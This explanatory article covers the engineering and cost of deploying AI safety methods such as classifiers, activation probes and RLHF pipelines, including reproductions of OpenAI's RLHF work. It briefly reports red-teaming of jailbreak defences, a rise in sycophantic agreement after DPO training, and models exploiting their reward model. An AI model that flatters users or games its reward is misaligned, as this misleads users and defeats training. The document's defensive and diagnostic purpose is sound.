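# Turning research prototypes of AI safety methods into production systems: the engineering work and its costs

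## What a safety method must satisfy before it can be deployed

A safety method for a large language model is a technique that makes harmful behavior by the model less likely or catches it when it happens. Most of these methods start as research prototypes, code that a few people write to test an idea on a model before publishing the results. To turn a prototype into a production system, a developer has to make the idea work inside a product, on the requests that real users send (production traffic) rather than on a test set prepared in advance. Most of that work is engineering, and little of it appears in papers.

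The engineering work depends first on where the method acts. Some methods, such as Constitutional AI, change the model itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a list of principles and used it in training Claude. After training, a method like this adds nothing to the cost of answering a request, because its whole effect is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but revising the method requires training the model again.

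Other methods act while the model runs, without changing its weights. An LLM classifier is a separate language model that judges whether a user's input or the model's output is harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens both. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the activations to shift what the model does. For example, a researcher might average the activations over requests that the model refuses, subtract the average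 over requests that it answers, and add the difference to the model's activations to make refusals more likely.

### Post-training and serving

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, and everything developers do to it after that is post-training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to the same request and people mark which they prefer. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers (each one a rollout), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm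 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Variants are common. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, and where a task has a checkable answer, a program such as a unit test can do the scoring. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document in a report of the same name, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

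Teams rarely run this sequence just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. Even for one release, the Olmo team ran each stage several times to find settings that worked. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days they needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A safety method that changes the model therefore has to fit in among other stages, remain effective through any later training, and do both again in the next round.

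An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, runs the trained model for many users at once and handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt and computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every attention layer. It stores these vectors in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each later token. In the second phase, decode, the engine generates the answer one token at a time, and each step reads the entire cache and adds an entry to it. Requests from different users share these steps. Under continuous batching, which *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes, a request can join the running batch without waiting for the others in it to finish. Users notice two delays, the time to first token and the gap between one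 token and the next (inter-token latency). In the breakdown in *Crossflow* (2026), the time to first token includes waiting for admission, queueing for prefill, prefill itself and any transfer of the cache to another machine.

Memory is often the tight constraint. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of one request's cache in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

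where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (units that do the attention computation in parallel), D the length of each head's vectors, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of length 128 and two bytes per number, needs 320 KiB for each token. A request of 32,000 tokens then takes about 10 GiB and one of 128,000 tokens about 40 GiB. A hundred simultaneous requests of the shorter kind approach 1 TiB, while a single H100, a common data-center GPU, holds 80 GiB.

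Any safety method that acts at run time competes for these resources. If an input classifier must finish before the answer begins, its running time can add directly to the time to first token. A check on every generated token can slow the whole batch, since the requests in a batch advance together. A classifier on the same GPUs as the main model takes up memory that could have held cache, so the system can serve fewer users at once. A researcher who runs a test set through the model overnight won't see any of these effects.

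### From a benchmark result to a release

A paper on a safety method has to show that the method has an effect. Researchers usually run a model on a benchmark with and without the method and report the difference, often using only one fairly small model because small models cost less to run. This is reasonable for research. Even the Olmo team, which was building a model for release, developed its post-training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter one.

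Tests on a small model can miss problems. Ettinger and colleagues point out that models trained with little compute often score no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. A safety method can't visibly lower scores that are already at chance, so any damage to these abilities will appear only in a more capable model. Published results can also come from models much larger than the team's own. In *What Broke & Why*, an account of reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) complains that the papers he relied on used models ten times the size of his, on clusters he didn't have, and left out the runs that failed. The team therefore has to measure the effect again on the model it plans to deploy.

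A team also has to check whether the method makes the model worse in ways it wasn't testing for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example from the Olmo pipeline. The rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user instead of giving its own best answer, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter model after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. A team that tested only for what DPO was supposed to improve would have missed the increase. When the experimenters trained on each of the two main sources of preference data separately, one produced a lower rate than the other. Testing each change by itself isn't enough either. In its 2025 account of a sycophantic ChatGPT update, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked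 beneficial individually, may have contributed to the problem in combination.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from a group at Google, describes the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." It is also the origin of the point that model code is a small part of a working system. The rest includes data collection, configuration, serving infrastructure, monitoring and "glue code" that moves data in and out of packages other people wrote. The paper estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. It argues that machine learning systems accumulate technical debt, the extra work later that results from moving fast now, in places where it is easily overlooked.

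That figure is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, and it referred to systems that did things like filter spam and place advertisements. But the general pattern has held up. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites later studies in which data, integration and operations dominated the work of deployment. This matters for safety methods because a research repository normally contains only the 5%.

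A method with an excellent benchmark result can still be unusable if it needs too much compute or raises too many false alarms. Anthropic's first classifier prototype held up against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), but it refused too many harmless queries and took too much compute to run. Excessive refusals are easy to overlook on a benchmark, which may contain as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. Nearly all production traffic is harmless, so a false-positive rate (the share of harmless traffic on which a classifier fires) that looks tiny in a paper can mean a large number of blocked users every day.

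The remaining requirements concern what happens after launch, which researchers can ignore in a paper because their experiment ends. Sculley and colleagues observed that when a model updates on new data, a decision threshold set by hand may no longer be valid. They also warned that when a system takes its input from a signal another team controls, even an improvement to the signal can break the system. An activation probe is exposed to this risk because it reads the internals of a model that another team retrains for reasons unrelated to the probe, and the activations can shift without causing any visible software failure. The probe therefore needs live monitoring and a person responsible for keeping track of it.

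### The acceptance list and the order of work

Put together, these requirements make a short list that a team can check a method against before release:

1. The method has its intended effect on the model that will ship, in its final form.
2. The model does no worse on other tests that matter, including those for other kinds of harm.
3. The extra compute, memory and time to first token stay within limits that the team set beforehand.
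4. The method blocks or refuses harmless requests no more often than a stated limit allows, measured on production traffic.
5. Live measurements show whether the method still works, and a change in them alerts somebody.
6. A named person or team owns the method and hears about model changes before they happen.
7. Operators can switch the method off or return to the previous version quickly, and have practiced doing so.

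Several of these requirements have a precedent in *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a rubric of 28 tests that grew out of production systems at Google. Under the rubric, teams should validate a model's quality automatically before serving it, try it first on a small scale (a canary), be able to roll it back, and establish that offline scores correlate with results on live users. They should also measure results by subgroup, because an average can improve by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by half. *The ML Test Score* answers the objection that all this is obvious with a survey of several dozen Google teams, in which no test had been implemented by more than 80% of them. The rubric mainly covers models that retrain continuously and make quick predictions, so it applies to language models by analogy. The requirement of an owner rests on the argument above about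 shared signals.

The last requirement is much easier for some methods to meet than for others. An operator can disable a classifier, a probe or a steering vector and leave the model as it was. When a method is built into the weights, the only quick way to remove it is to go back to an older model, and users lose every other improvement in the new one.

Getting a method through the list takes eight stages of work. A team first estimates the cost, to decide whether the method is worth attempting, and then reimplements it in its own codebase. Next, the team collects or generates the examples the method needs and trains the model itself or a classifier or probe. At the serving stage, it makes the method run within the limits on compute and latency. It then sets the threshold, the score above which the system acts. Finally, it releases the method to users and maintains it so that it keeps working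 as the model and the traffic change. Teams go back and forth between these stages; for instance, a poor false-positive rate often sends them back to the data. The cost estimate should still come first. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of comparable capability could double the cost of serving, and a team that discovers this only at the serving stage has already paid for the data and the training.

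## Estimating the full cost of a method from its paper

Researchers who publish a safety method normally give the cost of the experiment that worked, if they give a cost at all. A team that wants to adopt the method needs to know what it will spend to get the method working on its own model and to keep it working, which can easily be ten times as much.

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, use a formula from earlier work by Schwartz and colleagues that shows where much of the gap comes from:

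Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is a research result, E is the cost of processing one training example, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. (Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training.) Researchers commonly report E × D, the cost of training on the dataset, but mostly leave out H.

E × D is fairly easy to recover. If the appendix lists eight GPUs running for 20 hours, the run took 160 GPU-hours. If it gives only the size of the model and the amount of data, a reader can use the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens then takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that an H800 GPU can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations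 per second and that supervised training typically achieves 15% to 35% of this. On those assumptions, the run needs 39 to 90 GPU-hours. Training a model ten times as large on the same data takes roughly ten times as long, which is often the first correction to make. The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes into generating rollouts.

### The cost ledger

H is only one of the missing costs. The ledger below lists each cost a team should expect and how to estimate it when the paper doesn't give enough information.

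| Cost | Do papers usually give it? | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | In part; the values tried more often than the total compute | Multiply the number of values tried for each setting, or assume at least a dozen short runs |
| Discarded runs and seeds | Seeds sometimes, discarded runs rarely | Count the seeds behind the error bars; take a failure rate from the team's own training logs |
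| Data and labeling | Dataset size usually, hours and prices rarely | Multiply the examples needed, including those that filtering will remove, by a current price per label |
| Red-teaming labor | Sometimes, in developers' own papers | Multiply hours by pay for every design under test, not just the last |
| Engineering time | Almost never | Use person-months from a similar past project |
| Inference overhead | Sometimes, often relative to another system | Time a prototype on the team's own serving setup |
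| Harm to other capabilities | A few benchmarks | Run the full set of release tests with and without the method |
| Errors on real traffic | Only if the developer has a product | Run the method on logged requests, or on a public set of real conversations |
| Retraining for each new model | Almost never | Multiply the cost of a shorter repeat of the work by the number of releases a year |

The middle column is partly a judgment. Studies of reporting practice cover compute, code and data, but not most of the other rows.

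*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) offers a more careful method than counting for hyperparameter search. It proposes that researchers plot the expected score of the best model against the number of models trained, instead of reporting only their top score. Suppose a team trains four models with different settings, and they score 60, 62, 63 and 70. The paper would normally report the 70. But someone with the budget for one run should expect the average, 63.75, and someone with the budget for two should expect about 66.3, which is the better score averaged over all six possible pairs. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang et al., 2020) proves that the original estimator is biased and tends to underestimate. In this example it gives 65.7, because it also counts pairs that consist of the same run twice. The 2020 paper derives an unbiased replacement, though the difference is small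 for budgeting.

A team that has trained a few models of its own can also use the curve to estimate roughly how many more it would need to train to reach the published score. Dodge and colleagues applied the curve this way to earlier papers. They estimated that one result had taken about 18 unreported GPU-days, and found that another paper's researchers had given the baselines too small a budget.

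Labor figures are harder to find. One of the more informative papers is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Anthropic describes the successor to its first classifiers. Anthropic asked red-teamers to try to break the system, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, close to a working year for one person. That estimate excludes their work on the three other systems in the paper, one of which was the previous generation. They made about 1.5 million attempts on those three and about 198,000 on the final system, so a team that budgets from the final round alone would plan for only about 12% of the attempts.

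The same paper's contribution list credits 14 of the 29 authors with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and six with developing the probes and classifiers themselves (two people did both). The list doesn't give the time each person spent, so it can't be turned into person-months. Still, it suggests that a team planning to have two researchers put a classifier into production may be underestimating the infrastructure work.

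Harm to other capabilities and errors on real traffic are hard to convert into GPU-hours or dollars, so it's better to record them as rates and compare them with a limit. A small test set leaves these rates very uncertain. If a method flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% bound is three divided by the number of prompts). On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that would mean up to 30,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble the service's traffic, which they may not. Two systems that Anthropic had calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The public data overestimated the refusal rate in this case, but it could underestimate it in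 others.

The full cost of a method includes retraining it when the underlying model changes, even if the method is cheap. Anthropic did most of its probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this cost arose within a single research project.

### How much researchers report

Reporting on hardware has improved but is far from complete. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The researchers extracted the GPUs each paper mentions with a language model that they had first checked against 400 papers annotated by people. In 2020 about 30% of papers named an identifiable GPU model, and about 15% also gave the number of GPUs. By 2025 the figures were 57% and 49%, so about half of the papers still didn't fully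 specify the hardware used. Estimating the cost also requires the number of hours the GPUs ran, which this audit didn't measure.

An older study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), covers more kinds of information. It analyzed 10,405 checklists from submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors said they had linked to their code for only 46% of submissions. Readers can run and time shared code, so authors who don't share it have more reason to describe the compute. For the submissions without linked code, authors said they had reported every efficiency item in 30% of cases and none in 21%. These figures are self-reported and probably too favorable. At NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, authors said they had provided code for 39% of submissions in 2019, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 28%.

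NeurIPS now has a checklist item that addresses this problem. In the wording that *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, authors should describe the hardware, memory and running time, give the compute for each run, and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments. If every author did this with numbers, readers would not have to guess H.

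In practice an author can answer "yes" and leave the total out. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) answers "yes" and lists GPU types, running times, recorded GPU-hours and API costs in its appendix, but it acknowledges additional preliminary experiments that the recorded totals exclude. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), a paper on preference optimization, answers "yes" on the basis of its hardware, training setup and approximate compute requirements. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) answers "no" because the project had run loosely for about ten months and the authors hadn't recorded the information. Three examples can't show what is typical. Nobody appears to have published an audit of the answers to this item or of compute reporting in alignment papers, so the figures for language processing are the nearest substitute.

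### Development compute and the final run

A few organizations have measured or estimated H for whole models. Morrison, Na and colleagues counted 813 development runs, which took 680,000 GPU-hours, for a series of OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development emitted 159 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, about half as much as the 312 tonnes from the final training runs.

For the later Olmo 3 family the balance is very different. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82% of all GPU-hours. (They recall the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but the emissions figures above put it at a third, so the increase may be larger than they suggest.) They also broke the compute down by stage. The last column here is the total divided by the final runs:

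| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training (further training on selected data) | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 14 |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 5.6 |

Safety methods that change the model mostly act in the three post-training stages, where the multiples range from 12 to 35. DPO has the highest multiple because a single run takes little compute and the team tried many candidates. The totals exclude the 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic training data on a different type of chip.

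Applying these multiples mechanically would be a mistake, because they come from one organization that was working out a new recipe for a whole model. A team that starts from a published recipe can skip some of the search, though it isn't clear how much. Denain and Wu, of the research organization Epoch AI, estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. If followers could skip most of the exploration by learning from the leader, final runs should take up a much larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Their percentages show that exploration takes up most of the spending, but they can't serve as a multiplier for a single method because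 the totals also include basic research and models that the companies never released.

### Why the costs are missing

A paper may omit some of these costs because the researchers never incurred them. A university group has no production traffic, so it can't measure how often its classifier would block real customers, and it will never have to retrain the method for next year's model.

Failed runs add to the cost of developing a method, but a paper has no natural place to report them. Its results table has a row for each method and leaves out crashes and weeks lost to data bugs. If nobody recorded these at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct the total cost later, as in the ten-month project.

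Publishing incentives probably add to this. A common complaint is that reviewers reward a large effect and pay little attention to what it cost. The checklist data don't test that directly and are somewhat mixed. Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, so reviewers don't seem to punish disclosure. But Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with and without code had nearly the same acceptance rate, even though reviewers rated the ones with code as more reproducible. The acceptance rate for submissions that collected new data was about five percentage points lower than for others. Authors close to a deadline therefore seem to have little incentive to document costly work.

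Companies know their traffic, bills and retraining schedules, but they rarely publish how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both disclosed their spending when they went public. Epoch AI had to rely on reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* for OpenAI. When companies publish costs, they often give them in relative terms, as Anthropic does for its classifiers' inference overhead. Relative figures help compare designs, but an outsider can't turn them into a budget without knowing the baseline.

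Researchers can reasonably reply that a proof of concept doesn't need a deployment budget, because it is meant to show that an effect exists and whoever deploys the method will engineer it differently. In Anthropic's paper on its classifiers, for example, the production version used about one-fortieth of the compute of a design described earlier in the paper. A deployment budget based on the earlier design would have been far too high, and it might have persuaded someone to drop a good idea.

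The reply works for forecasts, but it doesn't excuse leaving out what the researchers actually spent, which they know better than anyone and can log as they go. Morrison and colleagues suggest that even a single number, the ratio of development cost to final training cost, would be a large improvement. The reply also fails when researchers claim that a method is cheap or that it beats another method. If they tuned their own method over 50 runs and the baseline over three, the comparison is unreliable whether or not anyone deploys the result.

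### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports a final run of 1,000 GPU-hours, already adjusted to the size of the model that the team plans to ship. The team has to find settings that work on this model, and it wants several seeds (repeats that differ only in their random starting point) because the same settings can give noticeably different results. It makes these assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | GPU-hours |
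|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 16 settings, each for a quarter of the full run | 4,000 |
| Seeds | The best two settings, three full runs each | 6,000 |
| Failures | The team repeats a fifth of this work after crashes, unstable training and data bugs | 2,000 |
| Total | | 12,000 |

The six full runs include the one that produces the shipped model, so the total is 12 times the figure in the paper. That multiple is at the bottom of the range for post-training in Olmo 3. If the finished model refuses too many harmless requests and the team has to revise the data and repeat everything, the total doubles to 24,000.

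A team that trusts the published settings more could try four of them in the sweep and run three seeds of the best one. At the same failure rate, this takes 4,800 GPU-hours, which is also a fair guess at the compute needed to repeat the work for a later model. If the company releases three models a year, retraining adds 14,400 GPU-hours annually, more than the original 12,000.

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the run in the paper costs $1,500 to $3,000, and the team's 12,000 GPU-hours cost $18,000 to $36,000. At an illustrative $20,000 a month, one engineer costs more than the upper end of that range in less than two months. Engineering time will therefore probably cost more than compute for a method of this size, yet papers almost never help estimate it. If the final run takes 100,000 GPU-hours instead, the same multiple gives a compute bill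 of $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and the size of the sweep becomes the main point to debate.

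## Reimplementing a published method, and why labs rarely reuse research code

Once the cost looks acceptable, the team has to get the method into its own codebase. Large developers seem to rewrite methods even when the researchers have released their code, though it's hard for outsiders to know how often, and developers have said little in public about why. A few of the reasons below come from people describing their own rewrites. The rest are inferences from how developers train and serve large models.

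### Reasons for rewriting

Sometimes there is no code to reuse, but this explains less than it used to. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used an AI classifier to check what the authors of 687 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference had released. About 77% had released code and data, 33% with trained weights and 44% without. Another 13% had usable data but no code. (The researchers checked the classifier's work by hand only for a smaller pool of papers.)

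The best-documented reason labs rarely reuse research code is that old code stops running. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes running and then rewriting code that OpenAI released in 2019. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for post-training with a reward model, and PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used. By 2023, the code ran only on machines with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which one cloud provider rented for about $31 an hour. A single GPU wasn't enough because the code lacked gradient accumulation, a technique for processing a large batch in small pieces. V100s with 16 GB ran out of memory, and the newer A100s didn't work with the old version of TensorFlow, the framework OpenAI had used. Part of the original data was also corrupt or missing, so anyone who wanted to use this method in a product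 in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite the code.

New code has similar problems on unfamiliar hardware. When Salunkhe and colleagues asked AI agents to run code from the 2025 papers, one agent failed to build the software in eight cases where the authors had released everything. Five of those builds failed because packages had no version for the cluster's Arm processors.

We can infer fairly safely that labs reimplement published methods partly because large models have to be split across GPUs (model parallelism). OpenAI's 2019 code splits each batch across GPUs, but every GPU holds a complete copy of the model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it doesn't fit on an 80 GB H100, and PPO typically needs three or four models in memory at once. Developers of large models have training systems that split each model across many GPUs. Moving the core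 of a method into such a system is probably easier than adding model parallelism to a research repository.

In-house tokenizers and chat formats are a smaller obstacle to reusing code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced a later OpenAI project on summarization with a different tokenizer, which raised the maximum length of a reference summary from 48 tokens to 53. A chat format with its own markers for turns and tool calls would also change where an answer begins and ends. But a team can adapt existing code to a new format, so these differences alone seem unlikely to cause a full rewrite.

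Licensing and security review are even weaker explanations for why labs rarely reuse research code. A company can't safely copy code from a repository without a license, and it may not want unreviewed packages running next to its model weights. These concerns are plausible, but they also apply to the open-source libraries companies already use, so they probably affect which code a team copies more than whether it copies any.

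Research code is often written for one experiment. As ACM Queue's *The Kollected Kode Vicious* points out, academia rewards researchers more for accepted papers than for how well their ideas work, so they have little reason to make their code run for other people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data, which succeeded for only two.

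Finally, a team may reimplement a method to understand it before trusting it. Hugging Face explicitly described its 2023 rewrite as educational and pointed advanced users to its library, TRL, instead. That was an open-source team, not a lab preparing a release, but the motive seems at least as strong for a safety method, because the team that ships it will have to diagnose its failures.

### Two reproductions of OpenAI's RLHF work

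Shengyi Huang is the first author of both the 2023 post and the 2024 paper, which together give an unusually detailed public account of what reimplementing a published method involves.

The 2023 post covers OpenAI's stylistic tasks, in which a GPT-2 model learns to continue a text with positive sentiment or vivid description. Huang and two coauthors rewrote the code in PyTorch, a newer framework, and got learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code. They didn't reproduce the summarization tasks from the same codebase. A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at the hourly price above, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the model's outputs didn't show the behavior OpenAI had reported.

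In a 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, known as the TL;DR task. They wrote a new pipeline and ran it on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with four random seeds for each. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 human-written summaries, trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million episodes. They used the same learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one at each stage.

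| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat a 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues therefore reproduced the trend that larger models gain more, rather than a particular number from the original. PPO also made summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer ones, but PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

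Two of the 1B runs failed, although a team that watched only the reward would have picked them as the best. They achieved higher reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The models were running words together without spaces.

### Four details and what they break

The 2024 paper lists 25 implementation details, and the 2023 post has a similar list. Most of these details look trivial, and a mistake in one typically produces no error message.

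The end-of-sequence token is a good example. It goes wrong like this:

1. GPUs process sequences in batches of equal length, so the code fills up short sequences with padding tokens and excludes those tokens from the training loss.
2. Some tokenizers have no padding token, and programmers commonly use the end-of-sequence token for both purposes.
3. The code then excludes the real end-of-sequence token from the loss as well.
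4. The model never learns to end a summary, and often keeps writing.

The same shortcut can corrupt the reward. Huang and colleagues train the reward model to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-sequence token, and their code locates that token by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the padding and end-of-sequence tokens are the same, the code reads the score one place too early. In an example they print, the score is 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token, 0.24 just before it, and almost always negative further back. An answer with no end-of-sequence token has no valid score, so they give it a fixed −1, as they suspect OpenAI did.

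That fixed score works only if the other scores are on a known scale, which is one purpose of reward normalization. In the 2019 code, OpenAI scored a sample of answers from the pretrained model, computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaced each raw score r with

(r − μ) / σ

The 2020 work only shifted the scores, so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. If a team leaves this step out and its raw scores average −5, the score of −1 given to answers that never end is better than average, so training pushes the model toward them. The scale also matters, because PPO maximizes the score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. If the scores vary ten times as much as they should, the penalty for drifting is effectively ten times weaker.

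The third detail is in the optimizer, the part of the training code that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second and adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by almost nothing. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply ε differently. If α is the learning rate, t the step number, β₂ the decay rate of v, and m̂ the average gradient after a correction for the early steps, the updates are

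PyTorch: α · m̂ · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε · √(1 − β₂ᵗ))

TensorFlow: α · m̂ · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε)

At the common β₂ of 0.999, the same ε is effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step. A programmer who copies ε from the other framework into PyTorch therefore gets larger updates early in training.

Hugging Face measured the effect of different Adam implementations by recording prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's code and replaying them. PPO divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability when the model generated the answer, and clips the ratio if it differs from 1 by more than 20%. After two epochs with PyTorch's Adam, PPO had clipped 2.0% of ratios, and the largest ratio was 1.81. With OpenAI's Adam, it had clipped 0.46%, and the largest was 1.23. With a version of Adam that the team rewrote in TensorFlow's style, it had clipped 0.52%,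 and the largest was 1.25. The choice of optimizer made little difference to the results on GPT-2, but on the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run.

The last of the four is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If it stays on, the same model assigns slightly different probabilities to the same answer each time. PPO's ratios then differ from 1 even before the model has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Both reproductions turn dropout off.

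### A procedure for porting

These reproductions suggest a sensible order of work, although neither compared it with an alternative:

1. Run the authors' code on the original small model and reproduce the published number. Save the inputs and the intermediate values.
2. Rewrite the method for the same model, data and settings. Match the intermediate curves as well as the final score.
3. Move to the in-house system one component at a time: tokenizer and data format, model code, reward model, optimizer, generation, and finally distributed training. Repeat the comparison after each.
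4. Increase the model size in steps, with several seeds at each.

The first step is worth some effort even if the team will throw the old code away, because papers can be ambiguous or wrong. OpenAI's 2020 paper gives the spread of the reward model's starting weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the model's vectors, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call the difference a typo. The two agree if the paper's number is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation, but someone with only the paper would have to guess. Salunkhe and colleagues found that for seven of the 100 papers in their benchmark, the released model card or configuration file contradicted a setting in the paper. If the code no longer runs, the team has to rely on whatever published numbers and training logs exist, and will catch fewer mistakes.

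Intermediate curves can reveal a mistake that the final score hides. The optimizer problem barely showed in GPT-2's results but was obvious in the clipping rate after two epochs. A team that checked only the final score would have carried the problem to a larger model, where it did more damage and cost more to find.

Changing one component at a time makes it easier to trace errors. The blog post *Failure to reimplement* (2018) describes trying to apply a language-processing method to genomic data without a reference implementation, and being unable to tell whether errors came from the data or the model. Small components are easy to test in isolation. Hugging Face computed the variance of the same nine numbers with each library's default function and got 0.0667 from TensorFlow, which divides by nine, and 0.0750 from PyTorch, which divides by eight. Some differences are too small to matter,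 so it helps to agree on a tolerance before starting. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by about 0.0005, which Huang and colleagues considered negligible.

| What the team sees | A likely cause | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| PPO ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout is on | Score the same answer twice |
| Far more clipping than in the original, from the first updates | The optimizer treats ε differently | Replay a saved batch through both versions |
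| Answers run to the length limit | The loss excludes the end-of-sequence token | Count the answers that end by themselves |
| KL rises faster than in the original | The code omits the sampling temperature when it computes probabilities | Compare token probabilities on saved answers |
| Reward rises while a separate judge's ratings fall | The model is exploiting the reward model | Read the outputs |

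The same approach should work for methods that don't involve reinforcement learning. For an activation probe, the team would run the same text through the old and new systems and compare the activations at the probe's layer before checking accuracy.

### Whether coding agents make reimplementation cheap

Reimplementing a method from its paper has long been unreliable even for people. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, reports that Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. PaperBench (2025), an early test of whether AI agents could do this work, gave them 20 machine learning papers without the code and graded their attempts on rubrics that the original authors helped write.

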